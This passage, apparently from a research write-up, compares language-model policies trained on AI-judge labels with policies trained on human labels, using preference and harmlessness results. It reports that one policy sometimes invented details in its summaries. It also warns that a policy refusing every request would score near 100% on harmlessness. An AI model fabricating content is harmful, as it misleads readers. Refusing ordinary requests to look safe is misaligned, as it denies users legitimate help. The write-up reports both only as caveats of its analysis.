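| Summaries, preferred to starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers, preferred to starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the policy trained on the judge's labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 22% of the summary pairs and 31% of the helpfulness pairs, but this had no measurable effect on how much people liked the results. Many of those disagreements may have been over close calls or mistakes by the human raters.

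An overall preference can still miss differences between two policies. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, where the policy trained on the judge's labels did not. The latter sometimes wrote less fluently. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

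The harmlessness result needs more caution, because a policy that refused every request would probably score close to 100%.

The helpfulness task also provides evidence that a judge no larger than the policy can train it to give answers people prefer. PaLM 2 XS directly scored the answers of a policy that started training as an exact copy of it. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's 66% of the time, similar to the 63% for a policy trained on labels from the much larger L model, although the two training methods also used the judge's verdicts differently.

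These evaluators judged answers to other people's requests. Kwon and colleagues came closer to testing a user's own intent in a pilot study where each of ten people chose the negotiating style they wanted from the agent, but they used only one version of GPT-3 as the judge. To find out whether a larger judge serves users better, researchers would need to train policies on each user's stated goal with judges of different sizes, then ask that user to compare the policies without knowing which judge had trained which policy.
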